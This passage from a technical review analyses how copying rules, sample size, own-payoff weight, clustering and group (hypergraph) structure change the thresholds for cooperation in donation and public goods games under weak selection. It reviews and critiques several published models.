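Collecting the terms in b on one side and those in c on the other produces the published threshold. For 100 agents with six neighbours, a sample of two and θ = 0.5, the one-link contest has a weight of 1 and the two-link contest a weight of 0.3. The sum is

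(−99c − b) + 0.3 × (−98c + 14.67b) = −128.4c + 3.4b,

which is positive when b/c exceeds 37.8. If agents sample all six neighbours at the same θ, the weight of the two-link contest rises to 0.5 and the threshold falls to 23.4. The one-link contest is as damaging as before, but the cooperator has more opportunity to make up for it elsewhere.

With θ = 0, only the two-link contest remains. The sample size then scales the whole left-hand side and drops out of the threshold.

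When s = 1, the sample contains no other agents, so the neighbour competes only with the agent that sampled it, one link away. This explains the puzzle of pairwise comparison, because that rule confines competition to adjacent agents, where a cooperator always loses. The death-birth rule confines competition to agents two links apart, and the imitation rule combines both kinds of competition.

### The threshold and the strength of selection

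The left-hand side of the combined condition, L, contains more than the threshold. To first order in the selection intensity δ, a lone cooperator takes over with probability

ρ<sub>C</sub> = 1/N + δL/(2N).

Allen and colleagues derived this for the death-birth rule, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues extended it to other values of s and θ. The sign of L shows which strategy selection favours, and its size shows by how much. The table gives L for 100 agents with six neighbours each.

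| Rule | Weight of one-link contest | Weight of two-link contest | L | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 0 | −99c − b | none |
| s = 2, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | −105.2c + 5.2b | 20.2 |
| Imitation | 0.29 | 0.86 | −112.3c + 12.3b | 9.1 |
| s = 2, θ = 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −58.8c + 8.8b | 6.68 |
| Death-birth | 0 | 1 | −98c + 14.7b | 6.68 |

At θ = 0, sampling s of d neighbours multiplies the effect of payoffs by d(s − 1)/[s(d − 1)], which gives the 60% stated earlier for two neighbours out of six. A small sample weakens selection because each candidate's payoff is compared with a sample mean that includes it with weight 1/s.

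Below the threshold, this weakening protects cooperators. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator has a 0.88% chance of taking over if agents see all six neighbours and a 0.93% chance if they see two.

A rule with a lower critical ratio therefore does not always give a lone cooperator a better chance of taking over. The critical ratio is 6.68 for a sample of two at θ = 0 and 9.1 for the imitation rule, and the sample of two does give the better chance when b/c is 10. But once b/c is above about 15.3, the imitation rule gives the better chance, because its L grows faster with b. At b = 20, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, the chances are 1.067% under the imitation rule and 1.059% with the sample of two. The difference is tiny, as all effects are under weak selection. So the finding that cooperation does best at θ = 0 with any sample of two or more holds for the critical ratio, but not for the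 chance of takeover at every b/c.

McAvoy and Allen make the same distinction for networks in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019). Other theorists had proposed ordering population structures by their critical ratios. McAvoy and Allen accept that this ordering is unambiguous, but argue that the critical ratio alone doesn't determine which structure better supports the emergence of cooperation.

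### An earlier account of the range of competition

Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, had already explained differences between update rules by how far competition reaches. In the fixed-size biological populations they considered, if help allows one individual to leave more offspring, others must leave fewer. Whether selection favors helping therefore depends on how closely those others are related to the helper.

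If the losses fall on individuals one link away from the one who received the help, the harm to other relatives nearby cancels the advantage of helping a relative. Grafen and Archetti calculated that a neighbour is worth −1/(N − 1) to the helper, the same as any other member of the population, on a scale where the helper itself is worth 1. This agrees with the one-link comparison above, which becomes −c − b/(N − 1) when divided by N − 1. Living among relatives slows selection in this case but doesn't change its direction.

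If the losses fall two steps away, the cancellation is incomplete and helping neighbours can be advantageous. In their example, a square grid of 576 individuals, altruism spreads when b/c exceeds 4.11. The two-link formula gives 4.04. The values differ slightly because they gave each individual a 1 in 121 chance of being its own replacement.

Grafen and Archetti's account also largely explains why death-birth and birth-death updating give opposite results. They built versions in which success affected death instead of birth. Choosing a parent at random and then letting success decide which of its neighbours dies had exactly the same effect as the usual death-birth scheme. Cooperation can evolve when success counts in the choice among a few neighbours, but not when it counts only in the choice from the whole population. When success counted in both, cooperation could still evolve, but the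 required benefit-to-cost ratio roughly doubled.

The partial-sample rule reproduces this doubling. If agents see all their neighbours and θ = 1/3, the one-link and two-link contests have equal weights, and in a large population the critical ratio is 2d instead of d. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe their approach as similar in spirit to Grafen and Archetti's, but it is new in deriving the range of competition from what agents look at when they copy.

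### What the method assumes and what it costs

The derivation relies on weak selection, because it calculates the arrangement of strategies as if agents copied blindly. Allen and colleagues tested the death-birth threshold on 100-agent networks of four irregular random kinds, with selection set so that cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, the reduction biologists had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The predicted thresholds were still highly accurate. But benefits affect fitness too, so weak selection is a poorer approximation where the threshold is high. At a critical ratio of 37.8, when cooperating reduces fitness by 2.5%, the benefits can nearly double an agent's fitness.

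Another assumption is that one strategy eventually takes over, but this may take too long to be of interest. Wang, Li and Szolnoki illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma under the death-birth rule on a grid of 10,000 agents. At a selection intensity of 0.01, the population soon settled on one strategy. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist in fluctuating proportions, and a fixation probability is of little use in describing such a population.

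The short formulas require a regular network. The derivation of t<sub>1</sub> = N − 1 relies on walkers visiting all positions equally often, which they don't do when some agents have more neighbours than others. Allen and colleagues' method still gives an exact answer for the death-birth rule on any network, but it requires calculating a meeting time for every pair of agents.

On a star, where the hub is every other agent's only neighbour, a one-step walk and a three-step walk always lead to the same kind of position. So t<sub>3</sub> equals t<sub>1</sub>, the benefit drops out of the comparison and no ratio is high enough for cooperation. But if a link joins the hubs of two large stars, the critical ratio is only 2.5. Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, and found that 71% of the networks had a positive threshold.

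The meeting times come from a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair of agents, so 100 agents give 4,950 unknowns and 1,000 agents give 499,500. Wang, Li and Szolnoki report that a personal laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 agents, and that the largest population in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a grid of 160,000 agents. Approximate algorithms help because most networks have few links, but the computation is still heavy.

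A new network changes only the meeting times, and a new game changes only the payoffs in the selection condition. A new copying rule requires a new selection condition, as the partial-sample rule did.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues relied on simulation to study that rule on irregular networks. With θ = 0 and an average of six neighbours, they found a critical ratio of about 7.2 on networks with a few highly connected hubs and about 6.4 on small-world networks, which combine mostly local links with some long-range ones. The regular network's 6.68 lies between the two. On each kind of network, the critical ratio was the same for every sample size above one, so this result doesn't seem to depend on all agents having the same number of neighbours.

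## Public goods games and the effect of clustering

In the donation game, seeing more neighbours lowers the threshold for cooperation if agents give their own results some weight, and otherwise doesn't change it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report an exception for public goods games whose groups form on a network with little clustering, where cooperation does better if agents look at fewer neighbours and weigh their own results more heavily. This follows from their formula, but only for small, densely linked populations, and only when the multiplication factor r is so high that agents get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

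### Payoffs that reach two links away

Each agent hosts a game for itself and its d neighbours, so it plays in d + 1 games with d + 1 members each. A cooperator contributes c = 1 to each game it plays in, and an agent's payoff is the average over all its games.

In the cube from the earlier example, three of the four agents on the top face cooperate, and the fourth, the focal individual, defects. Each group has four members, and we take r = 3. The focal individual's own group contains two cooperators, who contribute 2 in total. Multiplying by r gives a pot of 6, so each member receives 1.5. The groups of its two cooperating neighbours also contain two cooperators each and pay 1.5 per member, while the group of the defector below contains none and pays nothing. The focal individual earns an average of 4.5/4 = 1.125 per group.

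The cooperator at the opposite corner of the top face, two links away, contributes to those pots. If it defected, the focal individual's payoff would fall to 0.75. In the donation game, that agent has no effect on the focal individual's payoff.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, use the same kind of game and write the payoff compactly. We pick one of the agent's d + 1 groups at random, then one of that group's members at random. The agent's average payoff is r times the chance that this member cooperates, minus 1 if the agent itself cooperates. On the cube, this chance is 6/16 for the focal individual, so its payoff is again 3 × 6/16 = 1.125.

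The member picked is the agent itself with probability 1/(d + 1), so a cooperator gets back r/(d + 1) for each unit it contributes. A giver in the donation game gets nothing back, which is why some public goods games have a finite threshold where the donation game has no finite threshold.

### The same two contests with group payoffs

The copying rule is the same as in the donation game, so the same selection condition applies, and only the payoffs in the one-link and two-link contests change. A rival two links away now receives help from agents up to two links from it, who can be four steps from the cooperator. The calculation therefore also needs the meeting time t<sub>4</sub> for agents at the two ends of a four-step walk.

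We can find it in the same way as t<sub>3</sub>, using the chance that a three-step walk ends where it began. Such a walk has to go round a triangle, which happens with probability (d − 1)C/d². Hence

t<sub>4</sub> = N − 4 + N/d + N(d − 1)C/d².

Clustering matters here because triangles lengthen the time for which a cooperator differs from the agents four steps away, who help its rivals two links away. Triangles don't change t<sub>2</sub>, the corresponding time for the agents two steps away, who help the cooperator itself. Less of the benefit of cooperation therefore reaches those rivals. Clustering has no effect on the contest with neighbours, because that contest involves walks of at most three steps.

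Accounting for triangles also requires a stronger assumption about the network. On a regular network, some agents can belong to more triangles than others, and their meeting times can differ too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that the network is *vertex-transitive*, meaning that it looks the same from every agent.

After dividing by N, the two payoff comparisons become

u<sub>0</sub> − u<sub>1</sub> ∝ [r/(d + 1) − 1] − (r − 1)/N,

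u<sub>0</sub> − u<sub>2</sub> ∝ [r/(d + 1) − 1] + r[2 + (d − 1)C]/(d + 1)² − 2(r − 1)/N.

The bracket r/(d + 1) − 1 is a contributor's own net return per unit contributed. It is negative whenever the game is a dilemma, so a cooperator then always does worse than its neighbours. The middle term in the two-link comparison is the advantage of having other cooperators nearby, and it grows with C. The last term in each line is a penalty for finite populations, where part of the surplus of r − 1 that a contribution creates for the population goes to the cooperator's rivals. This penalty counts twice in the two-link comparison.

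### The critical multiplication factor

As in the donation game, the one-link contest has weight 2θ and the two-link contest has weight (1 − θ)ad, with a = (s − 1)/[s(d − 1)]. Adding them up and solving for r gives the critical multiplication factor that Wang, Zhou and colleagues published:

r\* = (d + 1)²[2θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)ad(N − 2)] / {2θ(d + 1)(N − d − 1) + (1 − θ)ad[((d − 1)C + d + 3)N − 2(d + 1)²]}.

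Sample size and own weight affect r\* only by changing the balance between the two contests. If agents ignore their own results and sample at least two neighbours, only the two-link contest counts, and

r\* = (d + 1)²(N − 2) / {[(d − 1)C + d + 3]N − 2(d + 1)²}.

This is the *two-link limit*, and it does not depend on sample size. If agents sample one neighbour, or if their own weight approaches 1, only the one-link contest counts, and

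r\* = (d + 1)(N − 1)/(N − d − 1).

This *one-link limit* doesn't depend on clustering. It also equals the threshold for a population with no network, in which groups of d + 1 form at random. As in the donation game, agents who rely almost entirely on their own results get no help from the network.

A larger sample or a lower own weight moves r\* from the one-link limit towards the two-link limit. Whether this helps cooperation depends on which limit is lower. The two are equal when the clustering coefficient is

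C\* = (d² + d + 2 − 2N)/[(N − 1)(d − 1)].

If C is above C\*, the two-link limit is lower, so larger samples and lower own weights reduce r\*, as in the donation game. If C is below C\*, both effects reverse. They must reverse together because s and θ act through the same balance.

The table gives r\* for 100 agents under equal weights, θ = 1/(s + 1), with the two-link limit in the last row. A triangular grid, where each agent has six neighbours, has a clustering coefficient of 0.4.

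| | d = 6, C = 0 | d = 6, C = 0.4 | d = 15, C = 0 | d = 15, C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 7 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| s = 1 | 7.45 | 7.45 | 18.86 | 18.86 |
| s = 2 | 6.83 | 6.17 | 19.07 | 16.10 |
| s = 3 | 6.58 | 5.73 | 19.17 | 15.03 |
| s = d | 6.30 | 5.27 | 19.40 | 13.14 |
| θ = 0, s ≥ 2 | 5.99 | 4.79 | 19.48 | 12.62 |

The reversal appears only in the column with d = 15 and C = 0, where going from one visible neighbour to all fifteen raises the threshold by just about 0.5. With C = 0.5, the same change lowers it by 5.7.

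In the degree-6 columns, selection under pairwise comparison favours cooperators only when r is above the group size of 7, where there is no dilemma. Sampling a second neighbour, with equal weights, lowers the threshold below 7, so selection can favour cooperators in a real dilemma. A higher own weight can undo this. At θ = 0.5 and C = 0, the threshold is 7.06 for samples of two and 6.97 for samples of three, so agents need to see at least three neighbours to bring it below 7.

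### The simulations at high and low clustering

Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated the game on two regular networks, one with C = 0.5 and one with C = 0. They estimated the thresholds as in their donation-game tests. With θ = 0, the threshold on each network was the same for every sample size above one. Under equal weights, small samples raised the threshold on the clustered network and lowered it on the unclustered one.

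They describe the other settings as those of the donation-game tests, which had 100 agents and a selection intensity of 0.01, with degree 6 in the simulations and degree 15 in the theoretical curves. Only degree 15 fits the result. There C\* is 0.03, so a network without triangles lies just below it. For degree 6, C\* is −0.32, and the formula rules out a reversal. (On a vertex-transitive network of either degree, C can't be exactly 0.5, because an agent has 15 or 105 pairs of neighbours, both odd numbers. The clustered network was therefore either not perfectly symmetric or had a C that only rounds to 0.5.)

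The theoretical threshold rises with own weight, θ, on the clustered network and falls on the unclustered one. With θ fixed at 0.9, the threshold curves for all sample sizes fall as clustering, C, increases, meet at C\*, and then separate in the opposite order.

The simulations support the algebra, including the change of sign. They can't show how common that change is, because they test only one unclustered network, and its degree is high for its number of agents.

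### Do loosely knit clusters explain the reversal?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easily defectors can exploit clusters of cooperators through group games in a network with few triangles. They argue that this makes the clusters fragile, so a cooperator does better to keep its strategy, and a higher own weight makes it more likely to do so.

If three cooperators are all neighbours of one another, each hosts a group that contains all three. If they stand in a line with no link between the two ends, only the middle one's group contains all three, and each end one's group contains two of the three. The end groups have smaller pots, and more of their members are outsiders who may be defectors.

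This explains well why clustering lowers r\*. The two-link limit is 25/7, or about 3.57, on a large square grid, where C = 0, and 2.94 on a large ring with the same degree and C = 0.5. But it doesn't explain the reversal, because clusters are just as loosely knit when d = 6 and C = 0, and larger samples still help there.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also attribute the difference between pairwise and group games mainly to sparse connections. Yet the reversal needs the opposite. Since C cannot be negative, C\* has to be positive for any network to lie below it, and this requires

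d² + d + 2 > 2N.

With 100 agents, each must have at least 14 neighbours for the reversal to occur. The minimum is 45 with 1,000 agents and 141 with 10,000. If the degree stays fixed while the population grows, C\* becomes negative and approaches −2/(d − 1), so the reversal disappears. In triangle-free networks of degree 4, such as the square grid, the reversal can occur only in populations of ten or fewer.

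The two payoff comparisons suggest a better explanation. Moving from the one-link to the two-link contest gives a cooperator an advantage of r[2 + (d − 1)C]/(d + 1)² from nearby cooperators, but adds a finite-population penalty of (r − 1)/N. For 100 agents with d = 15, C = 0 and r = 19, the advantage is 0.15 and the extra penalty is 0.18, so the two-link contest is harder for cooperators and giving it more weight hurts them. With six neighbours and r = 7, the advantage is 0.29 and the extra penalty is 0.06, so the two-link contest is the easier one.

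Low clustering contributes to the reversal by keeping the advantage small, but the population must also be small relative to the square of the group size. An agent's games then involve a large share of the agents it could ever compete with. For example, an agent with 15 neighbours and no triangles has 210 two-step paths leading away from it, which end at no more than 84 other agents.

The reversal can be much larger in a population even smaller than the simulated one. With 40 agents of degree 15 and no triangles, the one-link limit is 26 and the two-link limit is 46.8.

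### The reversal lies outside the social dilemma

The game is a dilemma only if r is below the group size, d + 1. Wang, Zhou and colleagues state this range when they define the game but don't compare it with r\* when they discuss the reversal.

If the top and bottom of the one-link fraction are first multiplied by d + 1, the numerator of r\* is a weighted sum of the numerators of its two limits, and the denominator is the same weighted sum of their denominators. As long as both denominators are positive, r\* therefore lies between the two limits. The one-link limit is always above the group size, because N − 1 is larger than N − d − 1, and in the reversed case the two-link limit is higher still. So **wherever the reversal holds, r\* exceeds the group size**, and selection favours contributing only once contributing is already profitable for the contributor.

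In very small populations, the denominator of the two-link limit can be negative, in which case a cooperator loses the two-link contest at every r. The conclusion still holds, because any positive r\* is then at least as high as the one-link limit.

With 100 agents and no triangles, d = 15 gives a two-link limit of about 19.5 and a one-link limit of about 18.9, against a group size of 16. The copying rule can change which strategy selection favours only when r is between these limits. At r = 19, for example, selection favours contributors under pairwise comparison and opposes them under the death-birth rule, but there is no dilemma, because each unit contributed returns 1.19 to the agent who contributed it. With d = 6, the two-link limit is about 6.0 and the one-link limit about 7.5, against a group size of 7. Part of this range lies within the dilemma, and larger samples and lower own weights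 reduce the threshold, as they ordinarily do.

Selection can oppose contributing even when contributing pays. Suppose that all 100 agents with 15 neighbours contribute at r = 17, so that each earns 16. If one stops, its payoff falls to 15.94. Each neighbour shares two of its own 16 groups with that agent, so the neighbour's payoff falls to 15.87. The agent that stopped is worse off, but it now earns more than its neighbours, and imitation depends on such differences. This is a form of spite, as with the negative thresholds in the donation game. The reversal concerns how high r must be to overcome this spite, not how cooperation survives free-riding.

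If r\* is below the group size, it is also below the one-link limit, so by the same reasoning the two-link limit is at most r\*. Whenever the threshold falls within the dilemma, then, C is above C\*, and neither a smaller sample nor a higher own weight can lower the threshold. On these networks, under weak selection, the public goods game follows the same pattern as the donation game.

Thresholds above the group size can also occur without a reversal. On the cube, C\* is negative, but the two-link limit is 6 and the group size is 4. In general, some combination of sample size and own weight brings r\* below the group size only if

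N[2 + (d − 1)C] > 2d(d + 1).

On a triangle-free network of degree 15, selection can favour cooperators in a dilemma only if there are more than 240 agents. With up to 120 agents, the reversal occurs and larger samples raise the threshold. Between 122 and 240 agents, larger samples lower the threshold, but not enough for selection to favour cooperators in a dilemma. With 100 agents, the reversal ends when clustering reaches 0.03, but the threshold can fall below 16 only when clustering exceeds 0.2.

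### Group games on irregular networks

The formulas for r\* and C\* require every agent to have the same position in the network. For irregular networks, Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated the same small-world networks and networks with hubs as in the donation game. They suggest that small-world networks may support cooperation in public goods games better than networks with hubs because they contain more triangles. When agents give their own results equal weight, though, small samples harm cooperation more on small-world networks than on the others. The small-world networks are better for cooperation if agents see all their neighbours.

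Theory for irregular networks has since advanced, although Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, still describe group games as less explored than pairwise ones. Wang, Yi and colleagues developed an approximate method for networks whose links can also differ in strength. It avoids the large matrix calculations that exact methods need by ignoring correlations between neighbouring strategies when it traces their common sources.

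They studied the death-birth rule, under which agents see every neighbour and ignore their own payoffs. Cooperation became easier in both group and pairwise games when links between agents with few neighbours were strong and links between hubs were weak. With such links, networks whose agents had different numbers of neighbours could do better than regular networks, and tests on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones supported the benefit. A stronger link in their model makes two agents both invest more in their shared games and be more likely to copy each other, so the gain need not come from copying alone.

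## Sampling people from several groups

In the group games described so far, the focal individual draws its sample from all its neighbours, whichever groups it shares with them. Lin and colleagues let it pick groups before it picks people, and found that cooperation depends on how the sample is spread across groups. If agents ignore their own results, consulting two people from two different groups is better for cooperation than consulting six people from three groups.

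### A network made of groups

The model uses a *hypergraph*, a network in which a link can join any number of agents instead of just two. Each link stands for a group, such as a committee, and an agent can belong to several groups. In the main version, every agent belongs to k groups of m members each. All groups play the same game, and an agent's payoff is the average of what it earns in its k games. An ordinary regular network is the special case where m = 2 and k is the degree.

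The focal individual picks G of its k groups at random, then q other members from each. It copies one of these Gq people with probability proportional to their fitness. As under the death-birth rule, it ignores its own fitness. If G and q are both 1, it copies one randomly chosen person regardless of fitness.

*Information diversity*, D, is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a sample come from different groups. To calculate it, take any one person in the sample. Of the Gq − 1 others, q − 1 come from the same group and Gq − q from other groups, so

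D = (Gq − q)/(Gq − 1).

D is 1 when the sample has one person per group and 0 when everyone comes from the same group. Two people from each of three groups form 15 pairs, three of them within a group, so D = 12/15, or 4/5. Sampling more groups never lowers D, and sampling more people from each group never raises it. Samples of different sizes can have the same D. It is 6/7 both for two people from each of four groups and for three people from each of five.

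### The threshold in the linear public goods game

For a large population under weak selection, the critical multiplication factor that Lin and colleagues derived simplifies to

r\* = m[(k − 1)(m − 1) + D] / [(k − 1)(m − 1) + mD].

The copying rule affects r\* only through D, and r\* falls as D rises. The table gives some values for agents who belong to six groups of four.

| Groups sampled, G | People per group, q | People in total | D | r\* |
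|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.37 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.37 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.88 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 3.59 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4 |

Consulting all 18 neighbours gives a slightly higher threshold than consulting one person in each of two groups. Lin and colleagues conclude that the source of information may matter more than the amount, and they recommend the sample of two as the way to get the lowest threshold with the least information.

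But a smaller sample also weakens selection, as in the donation game. In this example, when r is above 3.5, a lone contributor is more likely to take over if agents consult all 18 people than if they consult two, and the reverse is true below 3.5.

The differences in r\* are also modest when agents belong to many groups. The best sample lowers r\* by 16% here, and in general by less than 1/k of the group size. With groups of four, r\* can fall from 4 to 2.29 if agents belong to two groups each, but only to 3.80 if they belong to twenty.

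### Why more people from one group don't help

Suppose a focal individual may copy either a cooperator or a defector, and all three belong to the same group. Each cooperator contributes 1 to every group it belongs to. The cooperator and the defector receive equal shares of their shared group's pot, so the cooperator earns 1 less than the defector from that group.

In each of its other k − 1 groups, it loses only 1 − r/m by contributing, because it gets back r/m of its own contribution. It also has slightly better company there, since copying makes neighbours alike. In Lin and colleagues' approximation, a cooperator has on average 1/(k − 1) more cooperators among its fellow members in each group than a defector has. Over k − 1 groups this adds up to exactly one more cooperator, who is worth r/m. The cooperator's total disadvantage is therefore

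1 + (k − 1)(1 − r/m) − r/m = k(1 − r/m).

This is positive whenever r is below m. The extra cooperator elsewhere only makes up for the share of the cooperator's contribution that goes to its rival. Selection therefore favours contributing only when r exceeds the group size m, so that contributors get back more than they put in. Consulting more people in the same group adds more contests of this kind, so the threshold stays at m.

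If the two rivals come from different groups, the defector receives nothing from the cooperator's contributions. With k = 6 and m = 4, the cooperator loses 6(1 − r/4) by contributing. But it has one more cooperator than the defector across its five other groups, and on average another 0.125 in the group it shares with the focal individual. These extra cooperators add 1.125 × r/4 to its payoff, so the cooperator earns more than the defector when r exceeds 3.37.

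Members of the same group are neighbours, so comparing two of them is a one-link contest, as described in the earlier sections. People from different groups are usually linked only through the focal individual, which makes the comparison a two-link contest. D measures how many of the comparisons in a sample are two-link contests.

### Adding personal information

In a variant of the model, the focal individual counts itself as one more member of the sample. It belongs to every group it samples, so it never forms a pair that spans two groups. The number of pairs rises while the number of pairs from different groups stays the same, and D falls to

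D = (Gq − q)/(Gq + 1).

When agents also consider their own performance, D for a sample of two people from two groups drops from 1 to 1/3, and the threshold r\* in the example rises from 3.37 to 3.76. Larger samples lower the threshold, to 3.69 with three people from each of two groups and 3.48 with all 18 neighbours. Among samples that span more than one group, the recommended sample of two is the worst choice for cooperation. The recommendation therefore holds only for agents who ignore how they themselves are doing.

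The benefit of consulting more people in each group comes from diluting the focal individual's own result, whose weight is 1/(Gq + 1). We can hold this weight fixed by counting each pair in proportion to the product of its two members' weights. At θ = 0.5, the threshold for two groups is then 3.85 with one person from each and 3.87 with three, so consulting extra people from the same groups is again slightly harmful to cooperation.

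The same count explains the donation-game results. On an ordinary network every link is a group of two, so all sampled neighbours come from different groups. Without personal information, D is 1 for any sample of two or more, which is why sample size doesn't affect the threshold. In a large population the critical ratio is

(b/c)\* = 1 + (d − 1)/D.

With D = 1, the formula gives the death-birth threshold, d. If the focal individual weights itself the same as each of s sampled neighbours, D = (s − 1)/(s + 1). The threshold is then d + 2 for the imitation rule, and there is no finite threshold for pairwise comparison, where D = 0. With weighted pairs, the formula reproduces the large-population threshold of the partial-sample rule for every sample size and own weight.

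### Nonlinear games and the ordering theorem

In the linear public goods game, each contribution adds the same amount to the pot. Lin and colleagues also studied two games where this isn't true. One is the snowdrift game, extended from two players to a group. The other is the threshold game, which requires a minimum number of contributors. If too few contribute, all members lose the money they started with. Otherwise the contributions grow and everyone shares them, while defectors also keep their own money.

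The critical values in both games fall as D rises. In simulations with 500 agents in six groups of four, selection began to favour cooperators near the theoretical thresholds for seven combinations of G and q. Each data point came from ten million runs at a selection intensity of 0.01, and further runs at 0.05 and 0.1 gave the same pattern.

For the snowdrift game, they also compared the thresholds with the threshold in an unstructured population, where every possible set of four agents forms a group. At low D, the thresholds on the hypergraphs were higher than in the unstructured population, so the group structure hindered cooperation. At high D, they could be lower, so the same arrangement of groups can help or hinder cooperation depending on whom agents consult.

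The main theorem covers every multiplayer social dilemma. In such a game, everyone does at least as well when more of the others cooperate, defectors in a mixed group do at least as well as cooperators (and sometimes better), and everyone does better under full cooperation than under full defection. On any hypergraph where everyone belongs to the same number of groups and all groups are the same size, a rule with a higher D favours cooperation in every dilemma where a rule with a lower D does, and in some others. This holds for every initial share of cooperators, within the same weak-selection approximation.

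The proof compares a cooperator who has j cooperators among its fellow members with a defector who has j defectors among its own. In the linear game with four members, r = 3 and a cost of 1, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 2 as j goes from 0 to 3. Selection favours cooperation if a weighted average of these differences is positive. The weights depend on the hypergraph and on D, and a higher D moves weight towards larger j. In every social dilemma the differences never fall as j rises, so a higher D cannot lower the average.

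The theorem ranks all the copying rules from least to most favourable to cooperation. Network structures can't all be ranked this way because, as Lin and colleagues point out, each of two networks may favour cooperation in some games where the other does not. However, the theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage, and agents who belong to many groups gain little from a higher D.

### Unequal groups and the limits of the approximation

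Real groups differ in size, and some people belong to more groups than others. Lin and colleagues therefore ran simulations on two artificial hypergraphs, one with unequal group sizes and one with unequal numbers of memberships, and on two built from real data. The real data came from US Senate committees, with 257 members in all, and a classification of drugs, with 237 nodes. The drug data has a realistic pattern of overlapping groups, but not a social one. On all four hypergraphs, thresholds fell as D rose.

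On the hypergraph with unequal group sizes, D rises from 0 to 2/3 when agents consult two people in each of two groups instead of two people in only one. This change lowered the threshold by 11.6% in the linear game, 13.3% in the snowdrift game and 14.0% in the threshold game. Groups had six members on average, and the formula for equal groups of six gives a fall of 11.5% in the linear game. Unequal group sizes made little difference to the effect of D, at least in this case.

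The formulas use pair approximation, so they leave out the effects of population size and clustering, including the clustering reversal. Real groups often share several members, and the ordering theorem has not been proved for unequal groups.

An exact condition exists for any hypergraph, but finding the threshold requires solving a number of equations that grows as N<sup>L+1</sup>, where N is the number of agents and L is the largest group size. For 500 agents in groups of four, that is about 30 trillion equations. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) offers a different approximation for such games, in which the focal individual is more likely to copy people who share several groups with it.

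### Copying from successful groups

Agents may also look at how well a whole group does. In *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared five two-step rules. An agent first picks one of its groups, at random or in proportion to the group's average fitness, and then picks a member of that group, at random or in proportion to individual fitness. The threshold for cooperation was lowest when agents picked a group in proportion to its average fitness and then copied a random member.

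Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, derived approximate thresholds for versions of three such rules in which the focal individual may also pick itself. For large populations where any two agents share at most one group, the thresholds are as follows.

| Choice of group | Choice of member | r\* | k = 6, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By fitness | m | 4 |
| By fitness | By fitness | mk(m + 1)/[k(m + 1) + m − 1] | 3.64 |
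| By fitness | Random | mk/(k + m − 1) | 2.67 |

When agents choose a random group and then a successful member of it, they compare people only within that group, and the threshold is the group size, as in Lin and colleagues' model at D = 0. Choosing by group success alone gives a much lower threshold than any sample of individuals in the earlier table. This advantage appears only in groups of three or more, because in groups of two, choosing a successful group amounts to choosing a successful partner, and the threshold is the same as at D = 1.

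To see why it helps, take r = 3 and two groups of four, one with three contributors and the other with one. The average payoff from the game is 1.5 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so an agent who compares groups leans towards the one with more contributors. If it then picks a member of that group at random, it copies a contributor three times out of four. If it instead compares the members' payoffs, it leans towards the lone defector, who earns 2.25 while the contributors earn 1.25. The group average reflects the surplus that contributions create, but not the difference in payoff between contributors and defectors.

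This doesn't necessarily reduce the information agents need, because in both models the group average covers its members' payoffs from all their games, including those in other groups. An agent has to know how well the members do overall, but not what each one earned.

Overlap between groups lowers the threshold further. In one example from Wang and colleagues (2025), each of 1,000 agents belongs to two groups of four. If overlapping groups share only one member, the formula for group-guided copying gives r\* = 1.60. In their arrangement with the strongest overlap, where some groups share several members, it gives 1.23.

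### When the copying rules evolve too

In *When groups attract*, Wang and colleagues also let the three copying rules compete. Each agent either cooperates or defects, and uses one of the three rules. When it copies another agent, it adopts both that agent's behaviour and its rule. Occasionally it switches to a random combination instead, so no behaviour or rule disappears for good. Selection favours cooperation in this model if cooperators make up more than half of the population over the long run.

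The main result is that cooperation and copying guided by group success reinforce each other. Cooperators who consider only group success are more likely to stay cooperators, while those who look at individual payoffs are more likely to switch to defection. As a result, copying guided by group success becomes the most common rule among cooperators and the least common among defectors.

In the model, when all agents used the same rule, copying guided only by group success had the lowest threshold in each of 24 real populations of 31 to 510 people, including co-authors, legislators and pupils. In the five political populations, the average threshold was 0.10 times the average group size under this rule, 0.85 times when agents considered both group and individual success, and 1.21 times when they considered only individual success. Among 12,082 small hypergraphs of six to eight agents, the threshold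 was below the average group size in 99.69% of cases under the group-guided rule, but in only 0.14% and 0.02% under the other two rules.

The evidence that the rule and cooperation spread together is weaker. In a population of historians linked by joint papers, cooperators with the group-guided rule made up 15.1%, compared with 12.8% and 12.7% for cooperators with the other two rules. All three shares were below the 16.7% expected if payoffs had no effect. Together, cooperators made up about 41% of the population, even though r equalled the average group size.

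Across 16,469 random hypergraphs of 100 agents, hypergraphs with more cooperators also tended to have more agents using the group-guided rule (rank correlation 0.75). But these calculations set r at 1.17 times the average group size, so an agent in a group of average size got back more from its own contribution than it put in. Where the group-guided rule was the most common, its lead was usually small. Wang and colleagues also let rules and behaviour change at the same speed, but note that people may change how they learn more slowly than what they do.

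Group-guided copying needs at least two groups to compare. In a population that forms a single group, it becomes random, and when all three rules are present, cooperators always make up less than half the population. Wang and colleagues found that linking several such groups could raise the share of cooperators above half, whether the link was one shared member or an additional group containing one member from each. This happened most easily with groups of moderate size.

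### Related models and an experiment

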